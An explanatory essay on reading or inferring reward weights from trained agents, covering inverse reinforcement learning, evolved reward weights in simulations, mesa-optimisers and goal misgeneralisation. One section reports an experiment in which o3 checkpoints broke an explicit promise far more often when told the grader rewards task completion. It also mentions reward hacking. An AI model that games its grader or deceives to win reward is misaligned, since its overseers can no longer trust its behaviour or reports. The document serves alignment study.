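# Reading reward weights from trained agents to check what they aim at

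## Rewards, weights and what a trained agent aims at

Reinforcement learning trains software to make decisions by trial and error. The software, called an agent, observes a situation and chooses an action. A scoring rule gives each action a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. The designers choose the scoring rule, but they do not directly choose what the trained agent pursues, and an agent can score well in training while pursuing something they did not intend. One way to check for this is to describe the agent's apparent preferences as reward weights, a list of numbers with one for each thing it might seek or avoid, and compare them with what the designers intended.

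### A robot and three features

Suppose a robot has to cross a warehouse floor, square by square, and reach a loading bay without hitting any crates. At each step it observes a situation s (where it stands and where the crates are) and takes an action a (a move to a neighbouring square). Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, whose trained parameters are called network weights. These are different from reward weights.

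A feature is a measurable property of a situation or action. Three will do for the robot: f₁ is 1 on the step when it reaches the bay and 0 otherwise, f₂ is 1 whenever it hits a crate, and f₃ is 1 on every step. A linear reward multiplies each feature by its reward weight and adds up the results:

R(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + w₂f₂(s,a) + … + wₙfₙ(s,a)

With weights of 10, −4 and −1, arriving earns 10 points, a collision costs 4 and each step costs 1.

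Training pushes the agent to maximize its total reward over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the sum of these discounted rewards is the discounted return. A value function gives the average return from each situation onward if the agent keeps to its policy. Reward and value can differ a lot. For example, a step onto the square next to the bay earns −1, but that square has a high value because the bay is one move away.

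With a linear reward, one can discount each feature separately, average the totals over many runs, and apply the weights at the end. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) derive this in two lines in their textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. The average discounted totals are the policy's feature expectations. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot has two routes. On the straight route, it takes four steps and hits a crate on the second. On the detour, it takes six steps and hits nothing.

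| | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted arrival | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Discounted collisions | 0.90 | 0 |
| Discounted steps | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Return if a collision weighs −4 | 0.25 | 1.22 |
| Return if a collision weighs −2 | 2.05 | 1.22 |

With a collision weight of −4, a robot that maximises its return takes the detour. At −2 it drives through the crate, although the weight is still negative, and the switch happens at about −2.9. So the robot can do what the designers wanted to prevent even when the weight has the right sign, and the weight's size relative to the other weights matters as much as its sign.

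### Four things that are easy to confuse

Gammelli and colleagues write, "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent," and most textbooks have a similar line. This is a fine description of the problem that engineers give a training algorithm, but it conflates four different things when applied to the trained agent.

The intended aim is what the designers want the agent to pursue or avoid, and their idea of it is usually incomplete. The training reward is the formula they wrote down, or a model they trained to do the scoring. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the gap between the two with a designer, Alice, whose robot must reach a target over dirt paths and grass. Alice rewards quick progress and penalises grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't account for it, and a robot that maximises the reward may drive into lava. Training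 without lava could not have exposed the omission, because a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour where there is none. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a subtler gap in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a warehouse manager might add a bonus for keeping to the painted lanes because lanes are usually clear.

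The trained network may also have an internal objective. Finally, the inferred reward is the function that an observer recovers by studying the agent. The observer hopes it matches the internal objective and the designers hope it matches the intended aim, but it may not match either.

The "if it has one" needs explaining, since it is natural to assume that an agent trained on a reward carries that reward around inside it. Look at what training does. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the algorithm lets the robot complete a run, adds up the return G, and then changes the network weights θ:

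θ ← θ + α · G · Σ ∇ log π(a|s)

The sum runs over the steps of the run. Each term gives the direction to change the network weights so that the action taken at that step becomes more probable in that situation, and α sets the size of the change. The reward enters only through the multiplier G, so a high return pushes the weights strongly in that direction and a negative return pushes them the opposite way. The update never copies the numbers 10, −4 and −1 into the network. Deleting the reward function after training would not change how the robot drives. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) notes that a finished agent's actions no longer depend on the reward that shaped it. The trained parameters produced well-scoring actions, but they might encode little more than reflexes ("crate ahead, turn right"). Some other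 methods train a network to estimate value and choose actions from the estimates, but even that network stores predicted totals, in which the reward weights are mixed with everything the agent expects to happen next.

### Reward as a shaping force

The alignment researcher Alex Turner concluded from this in 2022 that reward shapes an agent, but that there is no general reason to expect it to become the agent's goal. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever rubbish goes into the bin. The computations active in the network at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those computations. The robot may later work out that the button triggers updates, but this gives it no motive to seize the button, because training never strengthened any tendency to seek button presses.

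Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want it, because it selects just as hard for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the bay is the only red object on the floor, selection for reward is also selection for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who mostly want other things. Turner's thesis concerns only agents that value the reward signal itself. It allows for plenty of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what its designers intended.

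Even so, the thesis has a counterexample within the kind of training that Turner was discussing. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online exchange about the thesis, describes a network that chooses between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull left. If the reward moves to the right lever after training has ended, the network keeps pulling left indefinitely, out of a habit that no longer depends on reward. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, behaves differently if it receives the history of its own rewards as input and is trained with the same algorithm. After the swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its network weights are frozen. This second network follows reward, so no fixed weight on "left lever" would describe it, but an observer who watched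 only before the swap could not tell the two networks apart.

Language models are a further complication because they learn about reward from text long before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted that this makes it easier for training to strengthen reward-directed thinking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and trained pairs of them further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, they said the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Copies from late in the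 run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards task completion and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

More training had made the model's behaviour depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The experiment does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some further purpose, so it does not refute Turner's strict thesis. It does rule out the assumption that reward stops mattering once training ends. It also bears on attempts to infer aims from behaviour because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

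### Networks with objectives of their own

Hubinger and colleagues ask whether training might produce a network that itself pursues an objective and, if so, which one. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system meets this definition, because that depends on its inner workings. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

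"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser, and calls its objective the mesa-objective. In one example, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a door in mazes where every door happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the agent may head for the red objects. That would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended aim in unfamiliar situations. The paper divides the overall problem into outer alignment, which means closing the gap between the intended aim and the training reward, and inner alignment, which means doing the same for the training reward and the mesa-objective.

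Why would training build a searcher when habits might do? For tic-tac-toe it would not, since a few rules give perfect play. The argument turns on variety. Suppose training has a budget P of optimisation effort and the agent will face N kinds of situation, each needing its own behaviour. Building a network that can do an amount x of searching for itself uses up f(x) of the budget, and the rest spreads across all N kinds. Each situation then receives

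(P − f(x))/N + x

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose P is 1,000 and a searcher with x = 20 uses up 400 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, pure habit delivers 100 units to each and the searcher delivers 80. With 100 kinds, habit delivers 10 and the searcher 26. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and give no confirmed case in a real network. They also concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

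Both positions deny that the training reward automatically becomes the agent's goal, but they differ on what to expect instead. Hubinger and colleagues mostly picture a single objective that a search process uses, in which case there is a definite objective that an inferred reward could match or fail to match. Turner allows for many separate tendencies triggered by different circumstances, in which case a single list of weights may be a rough average of things the network never combines.

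Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioural objective" for the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Every system has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, because one can always write a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. A reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly is therefore no evidence that the system has an aim.

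### The check, and what a weight could mean

With these distinctions in hand, the check itself is simple to set out. For the warehouse robot it goes like this:

1. Choose the features. The list should cover everything the intention mentions, along with rivals that accompanied reward in training, such as redness alongside doors. Whatever has no feature gets no weight, as with Alice's lava.
2. Obtain the weights, by reading them from the agent where its design allows that, or by inferring them from its behaviour, its outputs or its network's internals.
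3. Compare signs and relative sizes with the intention. Absolute sizes mean little, since doubling every weight leaves the ranking of routes unchanged.
4. Predict what an agent with those weights would do somewhere new. With weights of 10, −4 and −1, the robot should accept the six-step detour but drive through the crate if the only detour takes eight steps.
5. Build that layout and see.

Suppose the check gives a negative weight on obstacles for the robot. This could be a summary of the recorded runs, in which the robot chose routes with fewer collisions than the alternatives. It could be a prediction that the robot will keep trading distance against collisions at the same rate on floors it has never seen. Or it could be a causal claim that something inside the network detects obstacles and steers the robot away from them, so that disabling it would make the robot hit more of them.

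A weight can summarise a robot's past behaviour accurately even if it predicts new behaviour badly or doesn't describe what causes the behaviour. Suppose every crate in training stood on the left side of the floor, and the robot learned only to stay close to the right-hand wall. A weight on avoiding collisions would summarise its training runs accurately, but the prediction would fail the first time someone left a crate by that wall, and the causal claim would have been false all along. If the robot had instead learned many good reflexes for swerving, the weight might predict its routes very well on new floors, although no part of the network stores a penalty for collisions or weighs it against distance.

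Each reading needs different evidence. Records of past runs are enough to support the summary. Testing the prediction requires new layouts, preferably ones that separate crates from whatever appeared alongside them in training. Testing the causal claim requires intervening on the agent itself, which is easiest when the agent computes its choices from an explicit list of weights, because one can change a number and watch what the robot does.

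## Agents whose reward weights can be read directly

Researchers who simulate evolution build agents that carry their reward weights as a short list of numbers. Each agent inherits a list from its parent, learns a policy that earns reward under it, and passes the list on with random changes. Lists that lead to more offspring spread through the population. Researchers can print an agent's weights directly, so they don't have to infer them. If these exact weights are still misleading about what the agents aim at, better inference alone will not fix the problem in other agents.

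*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) traces the combination of evolution and learning to an algorithm from 1991. It describes evolution as setting the reward function over many generations, while learning sets the policy within one lifetime. The inherited weights are therefore a training reward, which the policy may or may not come to pursue. Nobody chose these weights with an intention in mind, so the nearest thing to an intended aim is fitness, meaning success at surviving and reproducing.

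### How a list of weights evolves

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulate a flat world in which prey eat scattered food and predators eat prey. At every step an agent receives this reward:

r = w_food·n + 0.01·w_act·|a| + 0.1·w_prey·s_prey + 0.1·w_pred·s_pred

Here n is the number of food items (or, for a predator, prey) that the agent eats on that step, and |a| is how hard it moves. The sensor readings s_prey and s_pred measure how close the nearest prey and the nearest predator in the agent's field of view are, from 0 (none in range) to 1 (touching the agent). The researchers fixed the constants 0.01 and 0.1 in advance. An agent moves and senses its surroundings on every step but rarely eats, so without these constants the movement and sensor terms would outweigh the food term. Evolution sets only the four weights w, each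 between −10 and 10.

A newborn gets its parent's reward weights plus random noise, which is usually small but occasionally large. It gets none of its parent's skill, because its policy starts as a randomly initialised network. The policy learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

An agent's energy level affects how long it lives and how many offspring it has. Prey gain 1 unit of energy from each food item. Every step uses a little energy, and moving hard uses more. The chance of dying rises with age and as energy runs low, and an agent whose energy falls below zero dies at once. The chance of reproducing rises with energy, but it stays small for prey until they have about 30 units. Selection therefore works through energy, which is not in the reward formula. An agent with a strongly negative movement weight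 could starve because it learned to sit still, which avoids nearly all the penalties in its reward function.

The first generation's weights are close to zero, and a run lasts about ten million steps. Kanagawa and Doya were looking for a negative w_pred in prey, which they call fear-like. "Fear" means only that seeing a predator lowers the reward, so the agent learns to avoid seeing one.

### Pitfalls that agents evolved to approach

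In one experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls and gave the agents a reward weight on seeing a pitfall. An agent that hit a pitfall lost 10 units of energy, as much as it would get from ten food items. They ran the simulation seven times with different random seeds. The agents died out in two runs, and the paper reports the other five. The weight on seeing pitfalls evolved to be positive in all five. The weights on food and movement also stayed largely positive, while the weight on seeing other agents was consistently negative.

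These agents get rewarded for looking at pitfalls, the most dangerous objects in their world. Anyone comparing the signs of the weights with what they expected would conclude that something had gone badly wrong. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that food is the reason for the reward. Uneaten food collects around the pitfalls, so an agent drawn to pitfalls ends up near food. This is risky, but the agent can still have more offspring overall.

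They offer three pieces of evidence. A snapshot from one run shows food clustered around the pitfalls, and a map from the same run shows that many agents died near them. A count of the damage agents suffered over their lives shows that some survived three or four collisions, so a productive forager can withstand a loss of 10 units.

The damage count supports the claim that agents can tolerate collisions. The map of deaths is weaker evidence, because agents would die near pitfalls whatever had brought them there. A run with the same pitfalls but food kept away from them would be a more direct test. The five reported populations are also the ones that survived, and the two that died out may have had different weights.

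Affordability can't be the whole explanation, however. In an earlier version of the experiment a collision cost 50 units, which often killed an agent immediately, and an aversion to pitfalls still failed to evolve. Kanagawa and Doya gave the food around the pitfalls as the reason then too. (Other settings, such as the birth rate, also differed between the two versions.)

The positive weight rewards being near a pitfall, because it multiplies a sensor reading that grows as the pitfall gets closer. The formula has no term for hitting a pitfall or losing energy. An agent that collides and survives loses 10 units of energy, but its reward on that step includes no penalty for the collision. An agent that dies learns nothing. The damage can therefore influence the weights only through selection, which could account for it only by adjusting the weight on seeing pitfalls. That one weight had to cover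 both the danger and the food that went with it. With a separate feature for collisions, the same population might have evolved a negative weight on collisions and a positive one on being nearby. Alice's reward function has a similar omission, the missing lava, but here the omission changes how an observer should read a weight that is in the list.

These agents are rewarded for being near pitfalls, but it would be wrong to conclude that they want to fall in. Recognizing this required knowing about the sensor, the reward formula and where the food was.

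### Predators, and two ways of surviving them

Most prey evolved a negative weight on seeing predators, but individuals with positive and negative weights coexisted in every run. Under the same rules, positive weights were more common in seeds 2 and 4, and negative weights were more common in seeds 3 and 5.

In seed 1, Kanagawa and Doya followed two lineages of prey that lived side by side. One had a high weight on seeing other prey and little aversion to predators, which favours staying in groups for defence. The other had a stronger aversion to predators, which favours keeping away from them, and it eventually replaced the first. Averaging the weights from a sample of the population while both were alive would have given values that matched neither lineage.

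The earlier version of the study suggests how prey that like predators can survive. Some prey with a positive w_pred followed predators around, and the space directly behind a predator is fairly safe because the predator can't see behind itself and its mouth faces forward. Prey with a higher w_pred were more likely to be eaten by a predator in front of them, but less likely to be eaten overall. Prey had the most offspring at two values of the weight, one around 6 and the other close to −10. Both extremes seem to have worked, for different reasons, so an observer who took only the negative value as a sign of self-preservation would have misjudged many of the survivors.

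Predators with wide mouths evolved a negative weight on eating, even though they live entirely by eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint kept the prey population from collapsing. In one wide-mouth run, the weights on eating and on seeing prey were high just before the number of prey crashed and the predators died out. But of the five wide-mouth runs they report, the predator population grew strikingly only in the one with positive weights.

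This explanation is plausible, but restraint benefits the whole population, while the energy from a catch goes to the predator that makes it, so greedier individuals should out-reproduce restrained ones until the population crashes. Alternatively, a predator with a wide mouth may catch enough prey by bumping into them that its weight on eating hardly matters. Consistent with this, Kanagawa and Doya report that the weight was larger in predators with small mouths, which get fewer chances to feed. Under either explanation, a predator with a negative weight on eating still eats, so anyone who used the weight to judge whether it was dangerous to prey would get the wrong answer.

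### Weights that serve survival indirectly

These results look less strange given that a good reward function need not reward fitness directly. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues define the optimal reward function as the one that leads a given agent, with its limitations, to the highest fitness. They then search for it in small worlds.

In one of these, a simulated bird moves around a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The reward function has two features. The first is 1 when the bird has just eaten, and the second is high when the bird does something it hasn't done recently in that place.

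| Reward function | Weight on having eaten | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| No reward (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for food usually gets stuck. Its world model treats what it currently observes as the whole situation, so it expects worms where it has found them before and doesn't search the other corridors. A large weight on novelty keeps it moving. Taken at face value, the best weights mean that the bird cares nearly seven times as much about novelty as about food, but it eats several hundred times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for food. The novelty weight compensates for a flaw in the planner, so the same weights might be a poor choice for a bird that plans better.

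Something similar may explain the weights on movement in an earlier model without predators. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) expected a negative weight because movement uses energy. Three of their five runs in the standard environment produced slightly negative weights, but the other two produced large positive ones. They guess that a reward for moving helps newborns by giving them something to learn from before they find their first meal. They add that this reward may get in the way once an agent has learned to forage.

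The agents' short lives make this guess more credible. Agents in that environment lived for 6,310 steps on average and updated their policies every 1,024 steps, so an average agent had only about six rounds of learning. Its reward weights show what it was learning to pursue, but its behaviour depended heavily on how much it had learned.

Some weights may have served no purpose. When Kanagawa and Doya added poisonous food, which reduces an agent's energy, the weight on eating it evolved to be positive in most runs. When they added food with a fifth of the normal energy, the weight on it ranged from mainly negative to positive. The weight on normal food was large and positive throughout. They conclude that selection holds the most important weight in place while the less important ones drift. They suggest that a dislike of poor food might help an agent prioritize the better kind. They offer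 no comparable benefit for a positive weight on poison, and there may be none, since a population can carry a mildly harmful weight for a long time. Printing the weights gives them all to the same precision and doesn't show which ones selection held in place.

### Why raw sizes mislead

Sizes are harder to compare than signs, because the size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. To see how much this matters, take a hypothetical agent from the pitfall experiment with weights of exactly 5 on food, movement and seeing pitfalls. Over 1,000 steps it eats one item, which is about the average rate in the standard environment of the 2024 model. It moves at strength 1 throughout, and it has a pitfall in view for 200 steps at an average reading of 0.5. Ignoring discounting, its reward adds up like this:

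| Term | Weight | Constant | Feature total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Movement | 5 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Seeing a pitfall | 5 | 0.1 | 100 | 50 |

The three weights are equal, but food supplies less than 5% of the reward. The constants also affect how the weights can be interpreted. If the researchers had left out the 0.1 and let evolution do the scaling, an agent with the same reward function would have had a pitfall weight of 0.5, and a reader might have concluded that pitfalls mattered a tenth as much to it as food.

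Multiplying everything out is an improvement, but the totals can still mislead. If the agent moves at full strength whatever it does, the 50 points for movement are the same for every option and cannot affect its choice. The choice depends on how the totals differ between options, as with the two routes across the warehouse floor. Working out how much of one thing the agent would trade for another is usually more informative. For the agent in the table, 20 steps spent near a pitfall at a reading of 0.5 earn as much as one item of food.

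*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies this approach to reward functions that researchers had written for self-driving cars. It compares the return G for a car that stays parked with a gamble between a successful drive and a drive that crashes halfway, and looks for the probability of success p at which the two are equal:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

For one reward function, p was one quarter. A car that maximised this reward would drive rather than stay parked as long as it completed more than one trip for every three crashes. On a 1 km route, this threshold is one crash per 0.83 km of driving (a third of a kilometre of successful trips, plus the half kilometre before the crash). As with the warehouse robot's crate, the penalty had the right sign but was too small, which is obvious only after converting to kilometres.

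Even the sign of a reward can mislead if you don't know what the agent would get otherwise. In another of their small worlds, Singh and colleagues put a hungry agent in a room with two boxes that contained no food for the first half of its life. The best reward function gave −0.05 on most steps and −0.01 when the agent had just opened a box. Both rewards are negative, but the one for opening a box is higher, so the agent learned to open boxes long before they contained food.

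### Weights that set priorities

Some readable weights in an agent are not reward weights. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved controllers for a pair of simulated e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The robots share a square arena with one patch of food, which a robot can detect only while on top of it. Fitness is the share of time that the robots spend on the food.

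In one design, three control channels compete to drive a robot's wheels. One explores at random, one turns away from the nearest obstacle, and one is a neural network that evolves with the rest of the controller. At every moment, each channel's priority is a weighted sum of an obstacle detector, a bid signal from the network, and two internal variables, fear and hunger. The channel with the highest priority generally controls the wheels. Montes-Gonzalez set the weights by hand, then evolved them in three separate runs. The weight from the obstacle detector to the avoidance channel started at 0.9 and ended at 0.79, 0.53 and 0.61.

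A weight of 0.9 here means that when the detector fires, the priority of turning away rises by that much. The weight directly affects each decision, so changing it can change the robot's next move, whereas changing a reward weight has no effect until the agent learns again. These weights don't score outcomes, and the robots receive no reward during their lives, so the weights don't show that the robots came to mind collisions less.

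Even as a measure of the avoidance reflex, the number is incomplete, because other weights feed the same channel. The weight from the network's bid to avoidance started at 0 and evolved to 0.53, 0.31 and −0.81. Suppose the obstacle detector and the bid both read 1, and leave fear and hunger aside:

| | Hand-set | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector to avoidance | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
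| Network bid to avoidance | 0 | 0.53 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 1.32 | 0.84 | −0.20 |

The weight on the obstacle detector fell in all three runs, but in this situation the priority of avoidance rises in run 1, barely changes in run 2 and falls below zero in run 3. Whether the robot then turns away also depends on the priorities of the other two channels.

The effects on behaviour were modest. With hand-set weights, the robots left the food 1.53 times per episode and scored 0.257 on a scale from 0 to 1. The avoidance channel treated the other robot as an obstacle, even though both were supposed to stand on the same patch, but avoidance came just before only 5 of 46 departures. More of the harm seems to have come from the two built-in channels taking over in about a third of all steps, mostly away from the food, and interrupting the network's search. With evolved weights, the robots left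 the food between 0.20 and 0.93 times per episode and scored about 0.36. Robots controlled by the network alone, with no built-in reflexes, averaged 0.587.

All of this fits Montes-Gonzalez's view that evolution shifted control to the network. It doesn't show whether the robots became more willing to hit things, because the measurements cover time on the food, departures from it and which channel was in control, but not collisions.

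## Fitting reward weights to an agent's behaviour

Most trained agents have no list of reward weights to read, so an observer has to infer the weights from behaviour. Researchers developed most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods to copy human experts and usually accepted any reward function that led to the right behaviour, which is not enough for an observer who wants to know the weights themselves.

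### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the requirement that the observed policy be at least as good as every alternative. Suppose the world has a finite number of situations, and let the vector R hold the reward for each one. Let P_a be the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one after action a, and write a* for the action the agent actually takes. The agent's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

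(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP_a*)⁻¹R is the policy's value function. The first bracket compares where the agent's action leads with where the alternative leads. In every situation, the agent's action has to lead to at least as much value.

If R is zero everywhere, all the values are zero and the condition holds whatever the agent does. Zero reward is therefore "always a possible solution to the IRL problem," as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* puts it. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all situations.

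The warehouse robot shows how little a single choice rules out. Subtracting the straight route's feature expectations from the detour's turns "the detour is at least as good" into

−0.14w₁ − 0.90w₂ + 1.25w₃ ≥ 0

The designers' weights of 10, −4 and −1 satisfy this. So do three zeros, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1, which would describe a robot rewarded for driving around and indifferent to the bay. Comparisons with other routes would rule out the weights of 0, 0 and 1, but can never rule out the three zeros.

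To choose among the rewards that pass, Ng and Russell look for one that makes the agent's action beat the next-best action by as much as possible, with a penalty λ on the total size of the rewards and a cap on each one. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most situations. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) rewrote this problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* so that standard software can solve it. Solving it for a 16-by-16 grid took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean identical up to scale, and a random reward would score around 0). The best policy under the recovered reward matched the true policy in 94% of squares. The constraints force the observed policy to be optimal, so the other 6% are presumably ties between equally good actions.

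The observer's choice of λ affects the result. Zhu and colleagues show that above a certain threshold, the penalty makes the method return all zeros again. The method can also return all zeros when an agent switches between conflicting subgoals, because no single informative reward makes all of its actions optimal. Their example is a simulated snake chasing a target that jumps to a new square whenever the snake reaches it. They split the record at each jump and fit a separate reward to each piece. If Turner is right that an agent may have many tendencies triggered by different circumstances, an all-zero result might be a sign of this, and splitting the record would be a sensible next step.

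### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with a linear reward and compare whole policies. With μ for a policy's feature expectations, its average return is w·μ, so two policies with the same μ earn the same return under any weights. Their algorithm therefore looks for a policy whose μ is close to the expert's, μ_E:

1. Start with any policy and compute its μ.
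2. Find the weights w, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. Stop if t is below a small tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy on the reward w·f, compute its μ, and return to step 2.

To see what this does to the weights, run it on a warehouse robot that always takes the detour, with the straight route as the starting policy. The first weights simply point from the straight route's totals to the detour's. The detour has more steps, so the step weight is positive, and the best policy under these weights is to circle an empty patch of floor forever. Adding that policy to the list gives new weights:

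| | Arrival | Collision | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weights | −0.09 | −0.58 | 0.81 |
| Second weights | 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.13 |
| Designers' weights, scaled to length 1 | 0.92 | −0.37 | −0.09 |

Under the second weights, the detour scores higher than both the straight route and circling, so the next policy takes the detour and the algorithm stops. It has reproduced the behaviour exactly, and every weight has the right sign. But the weight on arrival, the largest of the designers' three, is close to zero. Arriving ends the run and so stops the step penalty, which is enough to bring this robot to the bay.

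Abbeel and Ng say the method may never recover the expert's reward function. They guarantee instead that if the copy's μ is within ε of the expert's, the copy's return is also within ε of the expert's, for any true weights of length at most 1.

### Five styles of driving

They tried the method on a simulated highway, where the car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars. It can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five features record which of these places the car is in. Ten more record the distance to the nearest car in its lane, where zero means a collision. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles. They ran the algorithm for 30 rounds per style, then picked a policy by inspection.

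The demonstrator was a person, but the experiment is still a useful test of reading weights, because we know what each style was supposed to be. These are the weights that produced the chosen policies, for the six features that the paper reports:

| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
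| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

The nice driver's first priority is avoiding collisions. After that, it prefers the right lane, then the middle, then the left, and driving off the road comes last. The nasty driver hits as many cars as possible. The "right lane nice" driver keeps to the right lane but swerves off the road to avoid cars. The "right lane nasty" driver stays off the road and comes back to hit cars. The middle-lane driver ignores other cars, so it hits every car in that lane.

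Abbeel and Ng report that the learned policies mimicked all five styles and that the weights "generally make intuitive sense." The collision weights are negative for both nice styles and clearly positive for both nasty ones, but some of the weights don't fit the styles.

The middle-lane driver is meant to be indifferent to other cars, and its collision weight is so small that it would hardly ever affect a decision on this road, though it might if two lanes were otherwise equally attractive. A moment in the middle lane instead of the right lane adds 1.32 to the reward, about 140 times as much as a collision adds. The collision weight is positive, so reading only its sign would wrongly suggest that the driver likes crashing.

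The same driver's weights for leaving the road are much closer to zero than its weights for the other two lanes. If roadworks closed the middle lane, a car with these weights would drive on the verge, other things being equal, though nothing in the driving style requires it. The algorithm only has to find weights that separate the demonstration from the policies it has already tried, so it can set a preference that never came up to almost any value.

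The nice driver's weights for the middle and left lanes are almost equal, although the driver is meant to prefer one of them. In the strangest case, "Right lane nasty", the demonstrator spent 71% of the time off the road on the right and the learned policy spent 73% there, but the right lane has a slightly higher weight than that off-road area. The cars to hit are also in the right lane, so a reader would expect from these six weights that the car stays there. The nine distance weights that the paper leaves out presumably explain why it doesn't, so even a correct list of weights can mislead if it includes only the interesting ones.

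### Agents that usually choose the better option

The methods so far treat the agent's choices as optimal or look for a margin over other policies, which is awkward when an agent sometimes takes the worse route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give every path a probability instead:

P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) is the path's feature totals, and Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Boltzmann choice model, in which the odds of choosing one path over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. Of all the distributions that match the agent's average feature totals, it has the maximum entropy, meaning it adds no further preferences between paths.

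To fit the weights, one makes the observed paths as probable as possible, which leads to a simple update:

w ← w + η(observed feature totals − expected feature totals)

The expected totals are what the model predicts under the current weights, and η is the step size. If the model predicts more collisions than the agent has, the update lowers the collision weight.

Suppose the warehouse robot takes the detour in 90 of 100 runs, and the weights on arrival and steps are fixed at 10 and −1. With a collision weight of −4, the detour has a return of 1.22 and the other route 0.25, so the model gives the detour a probability of 73%. It therefore predicts 0.25 discounted collisions per run, but the recorded runs average 0.09, so the update lowers the collision weight. The weight settles at about −5.4, where the predicted probability of the detour matches the observed 90%.

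Zero weights no longer fit every behaviour, because they would make all paths equally likely. The overall scale of the weights also matters now, since doubling them all makes the predicted choices more consistent. If a robot takes the detour every time, each update lowers the collision weight further, because no finite value predicts the detour with 100% probability. Many trained agents are nearly this consistent, so the size of a fitted weight can depend on when the observer stopped the algorithm or on a penalty for large weights, such as the one Ziebart and colleagues use.

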